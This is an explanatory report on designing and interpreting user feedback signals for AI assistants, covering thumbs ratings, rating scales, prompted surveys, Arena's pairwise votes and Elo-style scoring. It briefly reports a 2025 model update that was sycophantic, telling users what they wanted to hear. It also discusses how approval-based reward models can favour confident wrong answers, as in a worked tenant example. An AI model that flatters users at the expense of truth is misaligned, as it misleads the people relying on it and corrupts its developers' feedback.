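# Designing user feedback signals for measuring AI helpfulness and alignment

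## What a user feedback signal is and what it is asked to measure

A user feedback signal is any recorded user action that someone treats as evidence about how good an AI response was. Users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can rate a response, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below it. Other signals come from what users do without being asked for feedback, such as rewording the question, editing the draft or closing the window. Developers use these signals to find faults in a product, decide which version of a model to release and, in some cases, train the next one.

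A thumbs-up does not show in what sense a response was good. "Good" can mean that the user was pleased, that the answer was true, that the user was better off a month later, or that the assistant behaved as its developer intends.

### The path of one rating

A hypothetical tenant gets forty days' notice of a rent increase and asks an assistant how much notice the law requires. The assistant tells her, clearly and politely, that thirty days is enough, but the law where she lives requires sixty. She does not know this, so she finds the answer helpful, presses thumbs-up and decides to pay the increase.

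The product's software then logs the rating, typically with the time, the rated response and the version of the model that wrote it. The log entry usually includes the conversation too. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation once a user has rated a response in it. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a similar arrangement. So the developer receives the tenant's question, the wrong answer and a mark of approval, but nothing in the entry shows that the answer was wrong.

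People use the log for different purposes. An analyst may show the share of thumbs-up on a dashboard, or read the conversations behind the thumbs-down to look for recurring faults. A team preparing a release may use the thumbs in an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a model and compares the results. If the tenant had been in such a test, her thumbs-up would have counted in favour of the version that misinformed her. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users before a launch and compares thumbs, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use.

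An engineer may also use the log as training data, often for a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train or test another model. A reward model trained on many ratings like the tenant's would give high scores to confident answers about notice periods, whether or not they were correct. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter in the company's guidebook for designers of AI products, advises teams that feed ratings back into a model to check first that the data can improve it and that both users and the system can interpret the feedback. The tenant's rating would fail that check if the team wanted a more accurate model.

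Suppose she is one of the users of a hypothetical assistant that has one million conversations a week. All figures for this assistant are illustrative. The response rate, meaning the share of conversations or responses that receive a rating, is 1%. Users leave at most one thumb per conversation, so the developer collects 10,000 thumbs a week, of which 8,000 point up and 2,000 point down. The dashboard shows 80% approval, but that figure covers only the 10,000 rated conversations and leaves out the other 990,000. If the developer tries a new version on 5% of conversations and users rate as often as before, the new version collects about 500 thumbs in a week.

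### Terms for describing a signal

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as the tenant's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is a binary rating because it has two possible values. In a pairwise comparison, the user judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Implicit feedback is evidence a developer draws from what the user does or says next, such as the tenant's reply "are you sure?".

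Implicit feedback requires no effort from the user, but somebody has to guess what the user's action meant. In Google PAIR's example, a person who interacts with a piece of content may want more like it, may have been trying to dismiss it, or may have been briefly curious. Chat logs have the same problem, because a user who stops typing may have her answer or may have given up on getting one.

Granularity is how specific a piece of feedback is about what it judges. Feedback can apply to a whole conversation, one response, one quality of a response (such as its accuracy) or one passage, as when a user highlights the words "thirty days" and marks them false. The user and the developer may disagree about which of these is being judged without noticing. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 eBay users for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* while the users tried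 out a prototype feedback tool. Even when the screen showed only one generated item, participants differed over whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the AI feature as a whole. The sample is too small to show how common this confusion is, but it does show that users can disagree about what a thumb means even when it is placed beside a single answer.

Reliability is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. If two tenants in the same position read the same paragraph and give it opposite ratings, reliability is low. Validity is how well a signal measures what its designer means it to measure. If a hundred tenants all approved of the thirty-day answer, their ratings would be perfectly reliable and quite valid as a measure of whether people liked the answer, but worthless as a measure of whether it was correct.

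Instead of asking people, a developer can prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade or compare responses. For example, the developer could give the judge the text of the tenancy law and ask whether the thirty-day answer agrees with it.

### What a designer may want to measure

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that when it defines rewards for training ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (a published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. When designing feedback signals, it is useful to split helpfulness into two items, because it covers both finishing the task at hand and doing the user good later.

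| Target | In the tenant's case | Can the user observe it when rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | She found the answer clear and pleasant | Yes, better than anyone else |
| Task success | She learned whether she could contest the increase | Partly; she believes she did |
| Correctness | The required notice is sixty days, not thirty | Only if she already knows or checks |
| Later benefit | She is better or worse off for having asked | No, it has not happened yet |
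| Harm to the user or others | She pays an increase she could have refused | Offensive or alarming text, yes; delayed harm and harm to third parties, mostly no |
| Conformity to the developer's stated principles | The assistant should have admitted doubt about local law | Rarely; she would have to know the principles |

How much evidence a user has when rating a response depends on the task. A programmer who asks for a short function can run it within a minute, so by the time she rates it she has fairly good evidence of task success and some evidence of correctness. Someone who asks for advice on a diagnosis or a divorce has almost no evidence of either. Timing also matters. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a new response prompts users to judge the answer before they have acted on it, so a designer who cares about later benefit would have to ask again afterwards.

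Satisfaction is still worth measuring. OpenAI credits user feedback for changes to tone, relevance and conversational flow in GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, and its *Model release notes* describe these as problems that benchmarks do not always reveal. Users are the right people to ask about them. But it is a mistake to treat satisfaction as a substitute for the other measures in the table. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in its A/B test, but the update turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgment.

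### Users and paid annotators

Much of the human feedback used to build AI assistants has come from people other than ordinary users. To collect data for the first ChatGPT's reward model, OpenAI (2022) asked paid "AI trainers" to talk with the chatbot, then sampled several alternative replies to a message and asked the trainers to rank them. Such annotators work from written guidelines. They rate what their employer assigns, so a missing rating is a management problem rather than evidence of who cared enough to give feedback. With enough time, they can also check a reply's claims, such as a statement about tenancy law, and they can apply a developer's principles because they have the text.

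Annotators do not share the user's purpose. An annotator who reads the tenant's question does not have a rent increase to deal with and may never learn how the matter ended. Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as cheaper, easier to scale, closer to the context of use and potentially more representative than the judgments of trained annotators. The claim about representativeness deserves caution. An assistant's users may well be more varied than its annotators, but in the invented case only 1% of conversations receive a thumb rating, and the users who give one are self-selected.

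Guidelines do not remove bias either. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's early wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. In practice, developers combine the two sources. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added further labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on both to reduce GPT-4's tendency to invent facts.

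### The chat feedback interface since 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it asked users to report problematic outputs through the interface, especially harmful ones that might occur in ordinary use. It also ran a contest from November 30 to December 31 in which people could submit harmful or untruthful outputs through a form for a chance to win up to $500 in API credits (*ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules*, 2022). This feedback was slow and wordy, and it focused more on risks than on user satisfaction.

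OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for December 15, 2022 describe a trial cap on daily messages, which users in the trial could extend by giving feedback. That gave them a reason to rate quickly, whatever the answers were like. Google PAIR lists lower-quality feedback as a possible drawback of paying for it. At users' request, OpenAI added a button in January 2023 that stops a response midway. Pressing it can serve as implicit feedback, but the signal is ambiguous because people also stop an answer once they have read enough.

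By May 2023, ChatGPT's interface had the feedback features that most later assistants share. Cooper and Zafiroglu document thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that each opened a text box, and checkboxes for harmful, untrue and unhelpful answers. The checkboxes followed a formula then common in alignment research, that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". When a user asked for a second answer, ChatGPT also asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. A year later, a thumbs-down opened a set of preset categories instead of a text box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two responses and asked the user to choose.

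Cooper and Zafiroglu describe this sequence as a steady narrowing from open forms to single buttons that supply training data. That seems right for the default path. The change is also practical, because a developer can count categories across thousands of complaints far more easily than read them all. However, a menu covers only the faults its designers thought of.

### What the main assistants offer in 2026

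ChatGPT still uses thumbs, as does Claude. To report a safety problem in ChatGPT, a user presses thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. In Gemini the buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response". The user can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment and attach the files they had uploaded, while legal complaints go through a separate menu. Google doesn't let school accounts and some work accounts add comments or attachments, so ratings from those users come with less explanation. Perplexity, an AI search engine, uses a flag icon below the answer. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez asks people who report a fault to describe both the error and the result they expected. A description of the expected result is more useful than a thumb for fixing the answer,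 but it takes the user more work.

Products for programmers differ more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", a question about the whole session rather than one response. Under its *Data usage* policy, Anthropic records only the rating and asks separately for permission to look at the transcript. It calls the survey a simple measure of product satisfaction and rules out training on it. A user with a specific complaint can type the command "/feedback", which sends the full conversation history, including code. OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out its models, has only a thumbs-down, which is off until an organisation's account owner enables it.

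Feedback collection is less consistent outside the big assistants. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, from chatbots to shopping sites, and found feedback tools in 32. These tools almost always collected negative feedback, but collected positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Lists of reasons always covered output quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. A product that collects only complaints cannot produce an approval rate like the invented assistant's 80%. If two products' feedback forms have different questions, a difference in their ratings may come from the forms rather than the models.

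## Thumbs and rating scales

Most of the feedback tools that Frik and colleagues inspected include a binary rating, usually thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The log stores one of two values, whatever the user's reason. Suppose the tenant's landlord asks the same assistant about his notice, and it correctly tells him that forty days is too short. He may press thumbs-down because he dislikes the news, and his entry will look the same as one from a user who caught a factual error. Other users press thumbs-down because the reply was slow, patronising or three times as long as they wanted.

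How users react probably depends a good deal on whether the assistant agrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) counted objections in users' messages rather than thumbs, but its results support this. When an LLM judge rated the assistant's position correct, real users objected 19.3% of the time if the assistant had contradicted them and 7.2% if it had endorsed their view. When the judge rated the position incorrect, the figures were 23.8% and 12.2%. Contradicting the user therefore raised the objection rate by about twelve percentage points, and being wrong raised it by about five. The analysis was exploratory, and correctness mattered more when a second model labelled 150 of the contradictions, with users objecting to 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. Even so, a rise in thumbs-down after a release may mean that the new version makes more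 mistakes, or only that it contradicts people more often.

Even among complaints about content, a thumbs-down covers different faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public AI reviewer of research papers that let users vote on each of its comments. Of 27,587 comments, 690 received a vote, 407 up and 283 down. False alarms, nitpicks and unreasonable demands for detail made up 71% of the downvoted comments. A developer would fix false alarms and nitpicks differently, because a false alarm is an error while a nitpick may be true.

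Some reactions don't fit either a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected people's private reactions to a chatbot's answers, written as they talked with it. Depending on the topic, 69% to 76% of the reactions were plain approval and 9% to 14% concerned relevance. Smaller shares concerned presentation, scope and partial satisfaction. A partly satisfied user who sees only two thumbs has to overstate their satisfaction, understate it or leave no rating.

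### How much information a thumb carries

Information theory sets an upper limit on what one thumb can convey. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If 80% of thumbs point up, as in the invented assistant, the average information per thumb is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

If 80% of ratings are thumbs-up, a thumbs-up carries only 0.32 bits of information, because the developer expected it, and a thumbs-down carries 2.32. The average is 0.72 bits per rating. If approval rose to 95%, the average would fall to 0.29 bits, so the average rating becomes less informative as more users like the product.

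Those 0.72 bits are information about which button the user pressed. A thumb can give far less information about any one quality of the answer. Suppose 80% of the rated answers are correct, and users approve of 82% of the correct ones and 72% of the incorrect ones. Overall approval is still 80%, but one thumb reduces the developer's uncertainty about whether the answer was correct by only about 0.007 bits, roughly a hundredth of the total. Resolving that uncertainty would take at least a hundred independent thumbs on the same answer, and in a chat product an answer usually has one reader.

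### Detecting a worse release

Thumbs are more useful in bulk, because averaging cancels out random noise. The invented developer wants to know whether a new version has lowered approval from 80% to 79%. It runs an A/B test with two equal groups, or arms, one for each version. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculation, gives the standard approximation for the number of ratings n that each arm needs:

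n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and p̄ is their average. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The value z₂ = 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.79, the top of the fraction is about 2.56 and the bottom is 0.0001, so n is about 25,600.

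At a 1% response rate, each arm needs about 2.6 million conversations to collect that many ratings. The table shows how quickly the requirement shrinks for larger falls. Its last column assumes that the developer splits all of its one million weekly conversations evenly between the versions.

| Fall in approval (illustrative) | Ratings per arm | Conversations per arm | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
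| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 2.6 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 650,000 | About 9 days |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 110,000 | Under 2 days |

Few developers would give half their users an untested version. If the new version gets 5% of conversations and the old one gets the rest, the new version needs only about 13,500 ratings, because the old version gets enough ratings to estimate its rate very precisely. But the new version would collect only 500 ratings a week, so the test would last about 27 weeks. These figures assume that ratings are independent. If a few enthusiasts supply many of the ratings, the developer needs more ratings.

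A serious fault in one topic can lower overall approval by less than one percentage point. Suppose tenancy questions make up 1% of rated conversations and the new version handles them so badly that their approval drops from 80% to zero. Overall approval falls by 0.8 points, which is too little for even the five-week test to detect reliably. A developer who cares about such a topic has to count its ratings separately.

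### Binary ratings and longer scales

A five-point scale could in theory carry up to 2.32 bits per rating, and it would let users report partial satisfaction. Survey researchers have spent a century studying how many points a scale should have. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on eleven scales, from two points to 101, and most did so again one to three weeks later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.88 for two points, 0.91 for five and 0.94 for eight or nine, then fell to 0.90 for 101. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with six to ten points, but not significantly less reliable than the five-point scale.

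The participants also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100. For letting them express their feelings, the two-point scale scored 18 and the five-point scale 64. For speed, they scored 87 and 85. The small difference in speed weakens the usual defence of thumbs, that anything longer is a burden. However, these participants had agreed to fill in a questionnaire, whereas chatbot users are trying to do something else and may find a longer scale more of a burden.

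Other research is less consistent about how many response options work best. In an influential review summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, Cox called two or three options inadequate and saw no gain beyond nine. By contrast, *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* cites evidence that personality questions with two options measured as validly as those with more. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and found that most favoured more than two points but disagreed about how many. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) still calls the findings inconclusive.

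People use rating scales differently. One user gives five stars to any adequate answer, while another reserves them for exceptional ones. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores. They can also make a scale look more reliable than it is, because a generous rater is generous each time. In an A/B test, random assignment spreads generous and strict raters evenly across the arms, so their habits add noise without favouring either version. When average stars are compared between two countries or products, users aren't randomly assigned, so differences in rating habits can bias the result.

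Volunteers may also leave most of a long scale unused. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos on the site had a five-star rating and that viewers were using the stars mainly as a "seal of approval". When most ratings are already at the top, a better product cannot score much higher, which survey researchers call a ceiling effect. If 80% of users gave five stars and the rest split evenly among the other four options, a rating would carry about 1.1 bits of information, less than half the maximum for a five-point scale.

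Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs in 2017. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reported that thumbs drew 200% more ratings than stars in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of users. Three times as many ratings can make up for much of the detail lost by using thumbs. For example, if satisfaction follows a bell curve and users press thumbs-up whenever it exceeds a threshold that 80% of answers exceed, a test based on thumbs needs about twice as many ratings as one based on exact satisfaction scores to detect the same small shift.

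The Netflix result may not carry over to chatbots, though. CBS News' *Netflix Ditches Star Rating System For 'Thumbs Up, Thumbs Down'* (2017) reports that the company explained it partly by what people thought their ratings were for. They believed stars contributed to a public average, but knew that thumbs taught the system their own tastes. An assistant's ratings are private in either format. Collecting more ratings also doesn't distinguish the landlord's displeasure from a factual complaint.

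Direct evidence on scales for rating language model responses is thin, and most of it comes from recruited raters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the students' average score was similar on all three scales (0.96, 0.94 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the students and the models was highest on 0–5 (0.85) and lowest on 0–10 (0.81). That is a reason to use 0–5 when checking an LLM judge against people. It doesn't show that 0–5 is better than a binary scale, because the study didn't test one and raters could enter fractions.

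LLM judges, too, leave much of a long scale unused. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had a model score answers from 1 to 10. The scores clustered at 7 and 8, and 43% of the answer pairs compared were ties.

A graded scale also does not give raters knowledge they lack. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) had participants grade their confidence in answers about abuse such as stalking through a phone. Their ratings agreed poorly with one another and did not differ significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and those they had judged imperfect.

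Two options seem the better default for rating buttons under every answer. Google PAIR argues that thumbs cover the useful range because "meh" gives a team little to act on, and one of Frik and colleagues' interviewees complained that five stars had "too many shades of gray". A designer who recruits raters or surveys a small sample of users can use five to seven points. DeCastellarnau found that in most studies, labeling every point in words improved reliability.

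Different qualities may also need different scales. After pilots, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used a five-point scale for whether a reply matched a reference in content, a three-point scale for style and a two-point scale for whether the reply was reasonable. Pilot participants had found a five-point scale confusing for style.

### Wording the question

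Most thumbs icons appear without a question, so users decide what they are rating and the developer can't know what they chose. A bare icon takes little space and suits complaints of every kind. A label such as "Helpful" narrows the meaning, but Frik and colleagues warn that it can steer users towards usefulness or appearance and away from problems such as bias. They prefer neutral labels such as "Share feedback". They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" option, because some of their participants saw thumbs as only a vote and looked elsewhere when asked to report something serious.

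Survey evidence favours asking directly for the specific judgment a designer wants. "How accurate was this answer?" should work better than "Do you agree that this answer was accurate?", because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. DeCastellarnau cites several studies in which direct questions gave better measurements. The wording is failing if the comments attached to ratings are about something else, for example if users who said "not accurate" mostly complain about length. Designers can also test the wording by showing each user one of two versions at random, with the same model. Any gap in approval beyond chance then comes from the wording.

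### Rating a response or a session

A rating on one response gives an engineer a specific text to examine. It suits faults confined to a single response, such as telling a tenant the wrong notice period. But an assistant can give four acceptable answers and still leave the tenant without a letter to send, and only a question about the whole session would reveal that. A session rating also suits coding agents, whose users care more about the finished program than about each message.

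Response ratings aren't working as intended if they cluster on the last message while the attached comments concern earlier ones, because users are then rating the whole session with the only button they can see. Session ratings are too coarse if an analyst reads the low-rated sessions and can't find what people objected to. Rating smaller units also leaves fewer ratings for each one. The AI paper reviewer produced about twenty comments per review and received roughly one vote for every two reviews.

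### Volunteered and prompted ratings

A permanent rating button doesn't interrupt anyone, and it catches strong reactions while they are fresh. But people choose when to use it. YouTube concluded that great videos prompted viewers to rate and that viewers were indifferent to anything less, so developers may learn little about ordinary answers from volunteered ratings. If the share of thumbs-up moves whenever the response rate does, the cause may be a change in who rates.

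Prompting users for ratings lets the developer choose which conversations to ask about. The invented assistant could ask about a random 1% of conversations. If, for illustration, 20% of those users answered, it would collect 2,000 ratings a week. That is a fifth as many as the thumbs collect, but the developer would know whom it had asked and how many had declined, which makes bias from missing ratings easier to study. However, Google PAIR warns that people who cannot avoid giving feedback may give meaningless responses, and advises making requests rare and easy to dismiss. Signs of careless rating are answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the question, or one option that is chosen most often whichever model wrote the response.

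With prompts, a designer can also wait to ask for feedback until the user has acted on the answer. The tenant could get the prompt after two weeks, when she may have heard back from her landlord. The delay is too long if few people reply or if their comments show they no longer remember the answer.

### Separate questions for correctness and liking

The landlord's thumbs-down is easier to interpret if the assistant asks him both "Was it correct?" and "Did you like it?", because he can answer yes to the first and no to the second. A developer who collects such pairs can avoid treating true but unwelcome answers as faults. Researchers often split ratings this way. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), for example, people rated, among other things, whether a response was clear, whether it answered the question and whether they liked it overall.

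The second question takes effort, so fewer people will finish. It may also add little information, because someone who likes an answer tends to think well of everything about it. In the mental health study, therapists rated responses from Google's Gemini above those written by humans on all six qualities. Gemini may have been better on all six, or a good overall impression may have raised every score. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to both questions, even on topics where the truth is often unwelcome, the second question adds little. A reasonable compromise is to keep the single thumb for everyone and ask both questions of a small random sample.

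### An option for "cannot tell"

When the tenant reads that thirty days is enough, she cannot tell whether the answer is correct. If "Was it correct?" has no "I can't tell" option, she has to guess or skip the question, and if she liked the answer, she will probably guess yes. Some of Frik and colleagues' participants similarly doubted that they could judge whether something was a legal, copyright or privacy violation.

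DeCastellarnau reports that many authors think an explicit "don't know" option makes survey data less complete and less valid, but that studies of its effect on data quality conflict. Much of the worry is that people who have an opinion will choose it to avoid the effort of answering. That is a good reason to leave it off "Did you like it?", since users know whether they liked an answer. The reason applies less to questions about correctness, because many users don't know whether an answer is correct.

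Suppose 10,000 users answer the correctness question, with 5,000 saying yes, 500 no and 4,500 "cannot tell". The developer should not report that 50% of the answers were correct, or apply the 91% "yes" rate among users who gave a verdict to all 10,000 answers. Sorting the "cannot tell" responses by topic shows where the developer needs expert checks instead of user ratings. If many programmers choose "cannot tell" for code they could run in a minute, they are probably using it to skip the question. Users are probably guessing if almost none of them choose it for medical or legal answers.

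## Choosing between two responses

A developer can also show a user two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In this pairwise comparison, the user doesn't have to decide how good an answer must be to deserve a thumbs-up. If the tenant sees one answer that says thirty days and another that says sixty, she also learns that at least one is wrong. ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to make such a choice, but the best-documented example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes.

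### How Arena collects votes

An Arena visitor writes a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models. To vote, the visitor presses a button for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, so a model can't win on its maker's reputation. Both models answer the same prompt, so neither loses because it got a harder question. For a fair comparison, the site must also choose at random which model appears on the left, since some voters favour one side whatever it contains.

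University researchers launched Arena in 2023, and it is now a company that sells evaluations to model developers. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. The site shows new and leading models more often, then gives frequent matchups less weight so that the extra exposure doesn't distort the scores.

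Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for heavily repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes when Arena strengthened it in 2025. Another filter removes conversations where the user tried to find out which model was answering. People may also vote dishonestly to move a model up or down, and Arena discards votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The filters don't address private testing or unequal access to Arena's data, both of which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises.

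In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a second source. It had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, which it calls battles. These battles begin partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena drops the cases in which the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from this source picks a winner.

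### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor a positive strength s and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths, s_A / s_B. The chance that A wins is then

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If each strength is written as s = e^β, where β is the model's score, dividing the top and bottom by s_A gives

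P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The chance of winning therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores. Arena reports scores on a scale like that of Elo ratings, which chess uses. On this scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

Solving for the gap gives R_A − R_B = 400 log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to one, so the gap is 400 log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points.

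Rating gaps add up, so two models can be compared even if visitors have never chosen between their responses. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A is about 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time. That prediction relies on the assumption that a single number describes each model. If A writes better code and C writes better letters, the result will depend on how often visitors ask for code rather than letters.

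Chess federations update Elo ratings after every game. The winner gains K(1 − E) points, where E is the winner's chance of winning, as predicted from the ratings, and K sets the size of the update. Beating a strong opponent therefore earns more than beating a weak one. Updating after each game suits players who improve or decline. The version of a language model that Arena tests usually stays the same, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. Arena fits all the votes together in a logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the recorded results most likely.

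The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. Arena's early method counted a tie as both a win and a loss for each model, which pulled their scores together as if the models were equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ties should be treated this way, using three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% were draws. When draws no longer changed the ratings, the ratings predicted later results, including draws, 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the rating system. A tie often means only that any competent model could have answered the question. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while a small gap between two models' ratings barely raised the chance of a draw.

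A developer who leaves ties out of the win rate should still report how many there were. Suppose 1,000 users compare a new version with the old one, and 330 prefer the new version, 270 prefer the old one and 400 call it a tie. The new version has won 55% of the votes that picked a winner, but only 33% of all users preferred it.

### How many votes a comparison needs

To find out whether users prefer a new version, the developer can test whether its share of decisive votes differs from 50%. With 5% significance and 80% power, as in the calculation for thumbs, the number of decisive votes needed is

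n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the new version's true win rate. For p = 0.52, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0004, so n is about 4,900.

| True win rate | Gap in Elo-style points | Decisive votes needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |

If the hypothetical assistant showed two answers in 1% of its conversations and half of those users chose one, it would collect 5,000 votes a week, just enough to distinguish a 52% preference rate from an even split.

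Comparisons can detect a change in satisfaction with fewer responses than thumbs. Suppose satisfaction follows the same bell curve as in the comparison of thumbs with stars, and users choose whichever answer satisfies them more. A fall in approval from 80% to 79% would then correspond to the old version winning about 51% of comparisons. Detecting that fall would take about 51,000 thumbs across both arms, but only about 20,000 comparisons. If half of the variation in satisfaction came from the user and the prompt, which both answers share, about 10,000 comparisons would be enough. However, each comparison requires the developer to generate a second answer and the user to read it.

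The same arithmetic converts gaps in leaderboard scores into win rates. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, a gap that corresponds to a 51% win rate for the leader. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points, so the leader would win about 55% of decisive votes against it. A company choosing among these fifteen models could reasonably give more weight to price or tests on its own tasks than to rank.

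Ranks can also change by chance, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each one. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's ranking software, OpenAI's o3 came fourth with 1,079 points and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. One model's interval lay entirely above o3's, and eight models' intervals, including that one, reached above 1,073, so o3 could have ranked anywhere from second to ninth among the ten models listed.

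### Are comparisons less noisy than ratings?

There are good reasons to expect a direct comparison to rank two answers more accurately than separate ratings do. When a developer ranks answers by their separate ratings, errors in both ratings affect the result. If the errors are independent and equally large, the difference between the ratings has an error √2 times as large as either one. A direct comparison involves a single judgment, and a generous rater can't favor both answers. The comparison is more accurate as long as its error is less than √2 times that of a single rating.

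Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, measured the noise in an LLM judge's ratings and comparisons of creative writing. They used 1,086 responses that experts had scored from 1 to 5. The judge, Qwen3-14B, rated each response five times and compared about 1,000 pairs, also repeatedly. The noise in rankings based on its ratings was 4.5 times the noise in its comparisons.

That ratio of 4.5 mostly reflects how poor the ratings were. When the experts' score rose by a full point, the judge's average rating rose by only 0.028, and the experts' scores explained 0.3% of the variation in its ratings. Almost any other method would have looked precise next to that. The comparisons were also poor, agreeing with the experts only 55% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The ratio also comes from pairs that the experts had placed one point apart. For pairs four points apart, which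 should have been the easiest, the noise in the comparisons was more than three times as high, and the advantage over ratings shrank to 1.4. The study is a reason not to ask this model for ratings, but it doesn't show how well people would rate or compare responses.

Arena's own records give better evidence about people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes both early and late in the period to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

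The likely explanation is that people got used to better AI. Individual voters, tracked by hashed network address, became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. Prompts may also have become harder. Controls for language, difficulty and topic barely changed the result, but the data contained no prompt text, so the controls may have missed something.

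Thumbs ratings are absolute judgments too, so the hypothetical assistant's 80% approval could fall even if nobody changed the model. Its engineers might then look for a fault that doesn't exist. One remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the test and measure how judgments of them drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

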